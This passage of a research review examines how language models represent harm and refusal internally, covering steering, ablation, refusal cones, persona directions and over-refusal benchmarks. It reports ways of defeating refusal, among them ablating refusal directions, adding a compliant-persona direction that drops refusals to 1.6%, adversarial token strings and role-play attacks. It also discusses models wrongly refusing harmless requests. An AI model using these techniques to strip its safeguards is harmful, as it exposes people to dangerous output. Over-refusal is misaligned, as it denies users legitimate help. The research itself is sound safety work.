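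| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction has the expected effect in both rows. Adding it changed a "No" to a "Certainly", so it can't simply be promoting refusal.

The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries something other than refusal, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm. The model already answered "No" for the cake, so a push towards that word could hide any increase in perceived harm. For the bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the answers measured only the model's assessment of harm, this would mean that refusal steering made a bomb seem harmless. It's more likely that the direction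 promoted the word "No", and that the answers therefore depend on more than the assessment of harm.

A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model that says "No" has answered the question, while a true refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name. They think the direction triggers words that convey refusal, and the context determines which ones. They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a concept.

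Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, adapted the test to newer models and used closely matched prompts. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors, and the harmless one is for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories of harm and subtracted the part it shared with a general harmfulness direction. They then used the remainder to steer the models on harmless requests.

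Across the 11 categories, directions with a larger effect on the model's answers about harm usually also had a larger effect on refusal, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 in the three models. Two categories in Qwen2.5-7B did not fit this pattern. The remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the requests, while the remainder for illegal activity raised the share by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%.

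Some of the 60.6 points may also be due to topic. If steering adds traces of hate speech to a harmless request, "Certainly" is a reasonable answer even if the direction represents only the topic. Park and colleagues compared their directions with random ones only in a separate experiment, so it's unclear how often steering with a random direction of the same size would have changed the answer.

### A detector that reads the harmfulness signal

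A monitor could use activations at the end of the instruction if they track harm better than the model's behaviour does. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which labels a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It is meant to stop the reply when it detects harm and otherwise let the model answer, even if the model would have refused.

Latent Guard was tested against Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, on prompts that the chat models had handled wrongly. On harmful requests phrased persuasively enough to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. It was also particularly good at recognising harmless prompts that the model had refused. The two results are stronger together, because a detector that called everything harmful would get every persuasion prompt right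 but every wrongly refused prompt wrong.

The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same when the researchers attacked the models by retraining them to accept harmful instructions. The refusal signal inside the models barely changed either, even though the models now behaved differently. The harmfulness signal can therefore outlast a change in behaviour, but this result does not show that the two signals are separate.

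The detector misses harmful requests when the harmfulness signal is absent at the end of the instruction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that harmful requests disguised as programming tasks scored about as low along the harmfulness direction as harmless requests did. The signal appeared only after the model started writing the harmful reply, and it was weaker than usual.

HARC is a training method that makes harmful prompts score high along both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and harmless prompts score high along neither. It reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data increased them to 23.9% and 33.9%, respectively. These results fit the idea that wrongful refusals result from a loose link between harmfulness and refusal. But HARC also penalises the model for changing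 its behaviour on harmless prompts, which could explain part of the improvement.

### Could the choice of token explain the split?

Chua and colleagues calculated the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, with the same labels, and changed only which token they used. A low cosine similarity between the directions could therefore mean that the model represents two concepts, or just that it represents one concept with different directions at different tokens.

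A single concept's direction can change a lot between token positions. Chua and colleagues also computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from the opening tokens of the reply. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the prompt and reply versions of the harmfulness direction was 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. For refusal, it was 0.10 and 0.30 at the same layers. A cosine of 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal at different tokens is therefore weak evidence that they are different concepts.

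The narrow range of activations that Reblitz-Richardson found just before OLMo-3's reply also appeared in the three other models he examined, with about 9 to 13 effective dimensions. He argues that this structure makes near-perpendicular directions for content and decision more likely, so low values are to be expected.

The harm and refusal directions are much more alike when both come from the same token. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) took both from the last token before the reply, in eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They built the harm direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it carried out. Where they could estimate both directions, the cosine between them was 76 to 97%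 of the maximum that noise in the estimates would allow.

The near match doesn't show that harm and refusal are the same signal, because the two contrasts overlap. The harm direction has the same confounder as Arditi and colleagues' direction, so it will contain some refusal. If models tend to refuse the worst requests, the refusal direction will also contain some harm. Zhao and colleagues' account also predicts the near match, since they hold that refusal dominates at this token.

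The clustering result is stronger evidence of two separate signals than the cosine. At one token, the harmful requests that a model answered were closer to other harmful requests, and at the next token they were closer to other answered requests. Each comparison is between groups of prompts at the same token, so a general difference between tokens can't explain this change.

Separation also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two prompt directions were most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between them stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other in later layers. When Park and colleagues added their leftover directions, which they had constructed to be perpendicular to general harmfulness, general harmfulness usually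 rose more in the following layers than when they added random directions.

The directions from the reply show a further problem with the labels. Chua and colleagues defined harmfulness as harmful replies minus benign ones, and refusal as refusals minus harmful replies. They averaged over the same tokens for both, and the cosine between the two directions at layer 27 was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A positive cosine means that refusals lay further along the "harmfulness" direction than harmful replies did, so that direction can't measure how harmful the text of the reply is.

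### Belief, vocabulary or grammar

Zhao and colleagues describe the signal at the end of the instruction as the model's "internal belief of harmfulness". They measure this belief by which cluster an activation is closer to, but activations can form such clusters for much simpler reasons than a belief.

Maruyama and Pace (2026), in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, tracked harmfulness directions across 39 stages of Olmo 3 7B's training. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even near the start, when the network's weights were still almost random. Such a network can't have learned what harm is, but different words still produce different activations, and a few words that are more common in one set are enough to separate the two. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training,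 scores on the reworded prompts were high again, so the finished model's direction reflected more than vocabulary.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues support the claim that activations at the end of the instruction track harmfulness better than the models' refusals do. Harmless prompts that a model refuses often contain alarming words, yet the activations for such prompts were closer to the harmless cluster. Steering also changed the models' answers to a direct question about harm. These results are better evidence than a high probe score, but they don't establish that the models have a "belief" about harm. That word suggests a settled judgement about a request, and a signal for dangerous subject matter could pass many of the same tests.

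A 2026 forum analysis argues instead that the refusal direction measures grammar rather than danger. It used nine models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, and 20 sets of four sentences. Each set expressed harmful and harmless content both as a command and as a factual statement. One set, for example, contained a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command for a candle, and a factual statement about each. Grammatical form explained about 64% of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for the other factors, compared with 8% for content. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

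Crossing the two properties is a sound design, but the analysis applied it to a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found. Its direction came from pairs of phrases that open a reply, such as "I can't" and "Of course", with activations averaged over all the tokens. Averaging dilutes the effect of changing a single word like "bomb" more than the effect of turning a command into a statement, which changes much of the sentence. The analysis also included models without safety training and did not test whether steering with its direction changed refusals.

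A follow-up used only commands and looked for a direction that separated harmful from harmless content. This direction also responded mainly to grammar. But it was the first principal component of the differences within pairs, and with standard centring that method removes any difference that all the pairs share, which here would be the harm. Park and colleagues used pairs with nearly the same sentence form on both sides, and taking the difference between the two sides' averages still gave directions that changed answers about harm, so grammar can't be the whole explanation. It could still contribute to the original refusal direction, because Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from different collections. A fairer test would score the forum's sentences along that direction, at the token it came from.

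### Evidence from larger models

There is less evidence for larger models. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but their method can't separate harm from refusal. Chua and colleagues extended their two-direction analysis to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In Llama, the directions separated most clearly at about the same relative depth in the 70-billion-parameter model as in the 8-billion-parameter one. Park and colleagues' reply-inversion results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

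Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in an agent setting, where the model could carry them out with software tools. With tools, the refusal rate fell from 96.8% to 29.5% in Qwen3-32B and from 89.2% to 60.7% in Llama-3.1-70B. A direction learned from conversations still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUROC between 0.758 and 0.913 across the eight models. At the same score along this harm direction, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, especially if the score was low.

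So the same harm signal can lead to refusal in one setting and compliance in another, including in a 70-billion-parameter model. There are two reasons for caution. The researchers read the harm signal at the token where it nearly coincides with the refusal signal, so their score does not measure harm alone. They also identified refusals differently in the two settings. They had another model judge the conversations, but checked whether the agents made the relevant tool call.

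Models that reason in writing before they reply may need a different test. Rodríguez and colleagues switched this reasoning off where they could, and Zhao and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, which comes before any reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the written reasoning could move the model toward or away from refusing. In such a model, the end of the prompt may be too early to look for the decision to refuse.

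## Whether all refusals share one direction

The experiments on harm and refusal mostly used dangerous requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. A user may ask for the phone number of a character in a novel, refer to an attachment that isn't there, or ask the model why it hit them. These requests put nobody at risk, but a good reply still declines them in some way. If every refusal depends on the same direction, removing the direction for refusing dangerous requests should also stop the model from declining these.

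A model might refuse through a single mechanism that many different reasons can trigger, or through several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal. Steering can't easily distinguish these possibilities, since pushing the activations in the right direction should produce refusals in either case. Ablation is more informative, because if there are several mechanisms, the others should keep working after a researcher removes one.

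### Searching for refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for vectors that control refusal, rather than subtracting averages as Arditi and colleagues had done. They started with a random vector and adjusted it while leaving the model's weights fixed. Training had three goals: adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

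The third goal made the intervention more selective. Removing a difference-in-means direction lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers to misleading questions. With the trained vectors, this drop was about 40% smaller on average.

The researchers then trained several perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ at once, so that every mixture of them would control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

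These mixtures form a cone. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would push away from refusal. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In tests of 256 directions from each cone, more directions failed in cones with more dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

Infinitely many directions can thus control refusal, but a model with such a cone could still decide whether to refuse using a single test. Suppose the activation contains two numbers, a and b, and the model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests have the values (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). Setting either number to zero lowers a harmful request's total to 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request. Every mixture of the two directions with non-negative weights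 also controls refusal in both ways, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone but only one threshold.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal, using sets of one to five in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough and more added little. Several methods found different directions that worked about equally well, which is consistent with the cones.

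The result was different when the model was instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions about physics. Removing even five directions had little effect on these refusals in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Removing directions taken from harmful requests didn't stop the refusals either, which suggests that a model can refuse without relying on the safety direction. The result for the five directions is weaker evidence of this, because Wang, Miehling and colleagues computed them at the end of finished replies. A direction that separates finished refusals from finished answers may not be the one that led the model to refuse.

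### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions u and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the part along u unchanged:

u·(h − (h·v)v) = u·h

This holds only at the layer where v is removed. The next layer takes the changed activation as input and may add a different amount along u. For example, if that layer normally copies some of v into u, removing v will also weaken u from that layer on.

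Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then removed each direction in turn and measured the other. Each removal weakened the remaining direction in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let h₍ₗ₎ be the normal activation at layer l, and let h₍ₗ₎ without v be the activation there when v is removed throughout the network. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

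cos(h₍ₗ₎, u) = cos(h₍ₗ₎ without v, u)

and the same equation holds with u and v swapped. Removing either direction must leave the other as strongly present as before, including any effect that passes through later layers. In practice, the search only penalised differences between the two sides, so the directions it found are approximately independent.

There were several such directions, though each new one tended to control refusal less well than those before it. Their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such increase. The researchers take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms.

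The two-number model shows why the evidence isn't enough to establish that conclusion. Its inputs a and b are separate, since removing one doesn't change the other and removing both lowers the total more than removing one, but they feed the same decision. Representational independence describes only how two directions affect each other, so it doesn't establish whether a later layer combines them.

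Gradient descent might also find directions that the model never uses on ordinary text. To test this, the researchers searched for strings of tokens that would weaken one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The strings they found weakened it and got the model to answer 36% of the time, so text can affect this direction. But the search also rewarded strings for making the model start to comply, so they may have worked partly by changing something else in the model. The researchers also trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

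### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Joad and colleagues started with different reasons for declining, comparing 11 kinds of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six kinds concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits: unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Two more are incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer. The last, drawn from XSTest, concerns over-refusal.

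For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a difference in means between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Directions from different samples of the same kind usually had cosines of at least 0.95, so the small samples don't explain the differences between kinds.

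The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and one for the model's limits and missing information. Ten of the 11 used the same pool of harmless prompts, so the differences among those ten must come from the prompts that call for refusal. The shared pool probably makes them look more alike, because the same average is subtracted to get each one.

### Steering along any of them

To compare the effects of the directions, Joad and colleagues assembled 200 test prompts in four pools of 50: harmful requests that the model refuses without steering, harmful requests it answers, harmless requests it refuses, and harmless requests it answers. The refusal rate on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on harmless ones therefore both start at 50%. A direction that improved the model's judgement would raise the refusal rate and lower the over-refusal rate.

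In Gemma, steering at full strength along each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% for harmful requests and between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. Accuracy stayed near 50%. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen. The researchers compare steering to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more, whichever direction they use.

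Part of this similarity comes from the strength of the steering, because any directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will produce nearly the same rates. At a more moderate strength in Gemma, all 11 directions gave refusal rates between 91% and 99%, but over-refusal was 38% to 40% for the four directions concerning limits and missing information and 56% to 82% for the others. At the weakest strength reported, over-refusal was 20% to 29%, below the 50% starting point, which doesn't fit a knob that always raises both rates together.

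The directions had clearer effects on the wording of refusals. When the model was steered along the humanizing direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. A judge model sorted 25 replies per direction by the reason given. In Gemma, all the refusals under humanizing steering cited the model's limits, and 76% of those under steering for incomplete requests cited an unclear question. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama, the most common reason under humanizing steering was safety, at 48%.

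### Which refusals survive ablation

Ablation produced larger differences between the kinds. Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety prompts, then tested each kind on 47 prompts that Gemma had originally refused. The table gives the share still refused for six of the kinds.

| Kind of request | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
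| Help with crimes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Treats the model as human | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No determinate answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Most of the non-safety refusal rates after the ablation are between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, so the remaining refusals must depend on something besides the safety direction. But Gemma refused all of these prompts before the ablation, so removing the direction also stopped more than half of its non-safety refusals. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because those models may not have refused every prompt before the ablation.

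These figures rule out the simplest version of the single-decision picture, in which every refusal passes through the safety direction. Refusals could still depend on a single decision made elsewhere. In the two-number model, a request with the values (1, 2) would still exceed the threshold after a is removed, because b alone is enough.

To look for a common component, the researchers built directions from prompts of many kinds and tested them on a pooled set of refused prompts. They report in their summary that a direction built by drawing prompts from all 11 kinds in turn undid 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma and 69.5% in Llama. In the detailed tables, however, these figures belong to directions built from other sets of prompts. The Qwen figure comes from prompts in a single safety collection, WildGuardMix, and the other two come from the best of five samples of short questions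 that the model had refused curtly. Directions built from three prompts of each kind undid only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. The evidence for a direction common to all kinds is therefore weaker than it appears from the summary.

Directions built from a single kind of refusal transferred poorly to other kinds, and in Gemma they undid at most 14.1% of refusals. Joad and colleagues read this as strong evidence for multiple directions, but these directions may simply have been weak, even on their own kind of refusal. The hate-speech direction undid only 0.6% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals, a group that includes refusals of hate speech. If a direction barely affects its own kind, its failure on other kinds is not evidence that they use a different mechanism. The choice of prompts also mattered a great deal, as two directions built from WildGuardMix undid 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's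 refusals.

### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues use their ranking of sparse-autoencoder latents by firing rate to explain why steering along different directions has similar effects. On their account, a core of latents is active in every kind of refusal, and more specialised latents shape how the model refuses. The different directions would then be different mixtures of largely the same latents.

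Steering with the average of the top ten latents for one kind of refusal usually raised both refusal and over-refusal, as steering with the original directions had. Randomly chosen latents had much weaker and less regular effects. The researchers also rebuilt each direction from its top latents. The rebuilt directions had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals, so these latents account for much of what the directions contain.

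For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the top 1,000 of the 16,384 latents in each layer of Gemma's autoencoders. Between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But only a few latents fire at once, so many of the 1,000 may have had firing-rate differences near zero. If so, ties or small differences in the shared harmless prompts could put the same latents on every list. The overlap among the ten latents used for steering would be a more demanding test.

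GPT-4 labelled the latents from the prompts that activated them most, and its labels fit the idea of a core and a tail. Some latents specific to one kind of refusal received labels such as "Exact future predictions" or "visual art request". The labels for shared latents were less stable. GPT-4 labelled one latent as responding to missing input when shown prompts from every kind of refusal, but to malware and doxxing when shown only prompts about crime. The latent may serve several kinds of refusal, or the label may mostly describe the examples GPT-4 saw.

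Topic is a confounder, since requests for hate speech and requests to transcribe audio differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusal. The researchers had a model label every prompt's topics and grouped the topics into 18 domains. Politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds of refusal, and technology and health in ten each. A single topic therefore could not identify any kind, but the kinds could still differ in their mix of topics.

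In a second, more direct control, the researchers rewrote 32 prompts of one kind to change the reason for declining but keep the topic, then built a new direction from them. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond Gemma's abilities, steering Gemma with the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing its limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The three rewrites towards safety had smaller effects, raising safety explanations from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect. The reason for declining can therefore influence a direction when the topic is fixed, though the control doesn't show how much topic contributed to the original directions.

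### Matching safety refusals with "I don't know"

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for topic more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a fictional character, which the model can't know, and another for the number of a resident in the user's building, which the model shouldn't give out. Each had a similarly worded counterpart that the model should answer. Subtracting the counterparts gave one direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for safety refusals.

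The two directions were much more alike than many that Joad and colleagues compared across similar categories. At the layer where they aligned best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, three of them trained to refuse for both reasons. Values were similar in the newer Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The matched prompts probably removed some differences in topic. But the team took activations from the last token of the prompt and kept only prompts that the models had handled as intended, so both directions would contain any signal that the model was about to refuse.

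A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals due to missing knowledge, but a probe trained on refusals due to missing knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The second probe may instead have learned to detect unfamiliar names, because the prompts about missing knowledge referred to invented people and things while their counterparts used real ones.

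The researchers propose that a model first decides to refuse and then specifies why. The part of the activation specific to missing knowledge stayed small through most of the network and separated from the safety case only in the final layers. Adding the parts of the directions specific to each kind of refusal also changed the reasons a model gave. These results are the best evidence here for a single refusal decision with many possible reasons, although they cover only two kinds of refusal. The late separation could also reflect word choice in the reply, so it doesn't show that the reasons for refusing were absent from earlier layers.

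Similar behaviour can come from different internal changes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions that make a small model decline questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. Steering along a probe's direction made the model's internal activity resemble its activity during real refusals, while steering along one latent's direction mainly produced activity tied to the opening of a reply. The resulting behaviour was indistinguishable, so counting refusals, as most steering experiments do, would miss the difference.

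### Refusal and the model's persona

A refusal may also depend on the persona, or character, the model has adopted. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to share information freely with instructions to withhold it. Adding it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered refusals on 313 forbidden prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Automated judges counted 42% of Llama's replies as harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic.

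The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. When Zhong and Li tried to restore refusal in Llama, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal, and that the persona determines whether a later stage expresses it.

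They also tried removing the persona direction after adding it. Removing it at layer 20, where they had added it, brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%, but this largely undid their own change. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%, so layers after 22 must have used the added signal. However, a vector added at layer 20 can affect only later layers, so the experiment can't show that persona normally acts so late.

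The result from layer 14 is also ambiguous. The judges counted 95.8% of those replies as harmful, but a different judge, which scored the amount of harmful information on a scale from 0 to 3, gave them an average of only 0.01. The replies weren't counted as refusals, but they had almost no useful harmful content. Adding the refusal direction early had changed the model's behaviour in a way the refusal rate didn't capture.

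The larger problem is that the persona direction may partly track refusal, because some of the contrasting instructions told the model to refuse or to treat every question as dangerous. Its low cosine with the refusal direction doesn't rule this out, since Wollschläger and colleagues found cones containing perpendicular directions that all control refusal. A better test would use contrasting persona instructions that don't mention withholding or refusing.

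*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) instead defines its persona direction as the change in activations when a harmful request is wrapped in a role-play. In a non-transformer model, these role-play attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time with refusal strengthened, 79.5% with the persona direction suppressed, and 17.5% with both changes. This suggests that role-play weakened refusal in a way that strengthening the refusal direction couldn't fully reverse. In the transformers tested, the persona direction was aligned with refusal instead of opposed to it, so combining the two changes may not work there.

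## What over-refusal reveals about the boundary

Most of the refusals in the experiments so far were correct. Over-refusals, where the model mistakenly refuses a harmless request, are useful for studying the boundary because something other than actual harm must have led to the refusal.

### Two tests built from harmless requests

The 250 harmless questions in XSTest come in ten types of 25, and each type looks dangerous for a different reason. One uses words with a second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another uses figures of speech, and a third asks what alarming terms mean. Röttger and colleagues sorted the replies by hand into answers, refusals and mixtures of the two.

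Llama 2's mistakes depended heavily on the type of question. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a video game, and partly refused the other one. It refused only three of the 25 that asked for public information about public figures and institutions. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning the model reacts too strongly to particular words. When they asked for good ways to kill time at the airport, Llama 2 declined to suggest anything harmful, then listed some pastimes.

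Vocabulary doesn't fully explain over-refusal. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life", so its reply reflected the game context. Removing the system prompt also cut full refusals from 38% to 14% with the same questions and model weights.

By 2024, newer models such as Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, therefore generated harder ones automatically. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one into five versions meant to be harmless but likely to be refused. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe, and about 80,000 passed. The benchmark also has a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts that several of the largest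 or newest models refused, and 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. Newer models usually refused fewer than their predecessors.

The automatic labels are a weakness, especially in the hard subset. When Cui and colleagues checked the three-model vote against expert labels, the vote had passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. They estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful too, and they believe the real share of harmful rewrites is below 10%. But even if only 1% of the passed prompts were harmful, a set of 80,000 would contain 800 of them, and selecting prompts that several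 models refuse tends to concentrate them in the hard subset. Unless later checks removed them, a direction built from "over-refusals" in that subset could partly reflect correct refusals.

### Over-refusal rates in 2026

Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests on ordinary tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The results cover both the model that developers reach through a programming interface, tested with no standing instructions, and the chat app, which adds them.

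| Model | Harmless requests refused, bare model | Harmless requests refused, chat app | Harmful requests handled safely, bare model | Harmful requests handled safely, chat app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

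The app's instructions made all four models safer on harmful requests but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a much larger version of this trade-off. Yet the trade-off isn't fixed. Without instructions, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests about equally well, but Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of the harmless ones, while Fable 5 refused only 0.01%.

These rates aren't comparable with OR-Bench's, because Cui and colleagues designed their prompts to provoke refusals. An average over 16 policy areas can also hide high rates in a few of them. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier model, gives that model's rate as 0.23%, with refusals mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In its June 2026 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably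 than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity-related coding tasks, but also over-refused more.

Users can get far more refusals than the table suggests, because Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards used in production. Those safeguards include classifiers that block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity, along with some harmless ones. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes results from two outside testing firms. Artificial Analysis found that the Fable 5 product switched to an older model on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards, and those on Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

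A block by a separate classifier reveals little about how the model itself decides to refuse. The model's own over-refusals are now rare. At a rate of 0.34%, a researcher would need to try about 300 harmless prompts to find one. The experiments below therefore use smaller open models that over-refuse often enough to study, and the results may not carry over to the most capable models.

### Three explanations and what they predict

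A model might refuse a harmless request because its internal signal for harm wrongly marks the request as harmful, or it might refuse even though the signal is correct. The decision might also depend on the surrounding task, so that the model discusses a text in one setting and refuses to discuss it in another. These explanations predict different activations.

| Explanation | What the activations should show | What should correct the error |
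|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges harm | Refused look-alikes resemble harmful requests wherever harm is readable | Lowering the harm signal |
| The model judges harm correctly but refuses | Refused look-alikes resemble harmless requests on harm, but refused requests on refusal | Weakening the refusal signal, without changing the harm signal |
| The task changes the decision | The shift towards refusal differs from task to task | A separate correction for each task |

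Lexical overfitting is equally consistent with the first two explanations. The word "kill" could raise the model's estimate of harm, or it could trigger a refusal directly while that estimate stays low. Zhao and colleagues' work on the harmfulness signal supports the second explanation for plain requests, because the model's representations of refused harmless prompts lay closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the instruction.

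The wording of a refusal can't show which of the three explanations is correct. Llama 2's reply about Call of Duty mentions video games, which suggests that the model had the context and refused anyway. But a model gives its reason after it has begun to refuse, and that reason may not be the actual cause. The three explanations can also all be true, each accounting for different errors.

### An early test in Llama 2

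Wang and colleagues tested whether they could remove wrongful refusals while keeping correct ones. They built a false-refusal vector by taking activations on prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that the model leaned towards refusing, and subtracting activations on ordinary requests. In Llama 2 7B, this raw vector overlapped so much with correct refusal that ablating it made the model answer 46.1% of harmful requests.

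They therefore orthogonalised the vector against the direction for correct refusals. Ablating the adjusted vector raised compliance with hard harmless prompts from 14.8% to 65.6%, while compliance with harmful requests rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

We would expect this entanglement under either of the first two explanations. Both kinds of refusal could depend on the same estimate of harm, or they could share only the final signal to refuse. The adjusted vector's success shows that some of what drives wrongful refusals lies outside the direction for correct ones, but it doesn't show what that is. Refused look-alikes differ from ordinary requests in vocabulary, topic and authorship (Mixtral wrote the look-alikes), and the vector could reflect all three differences.

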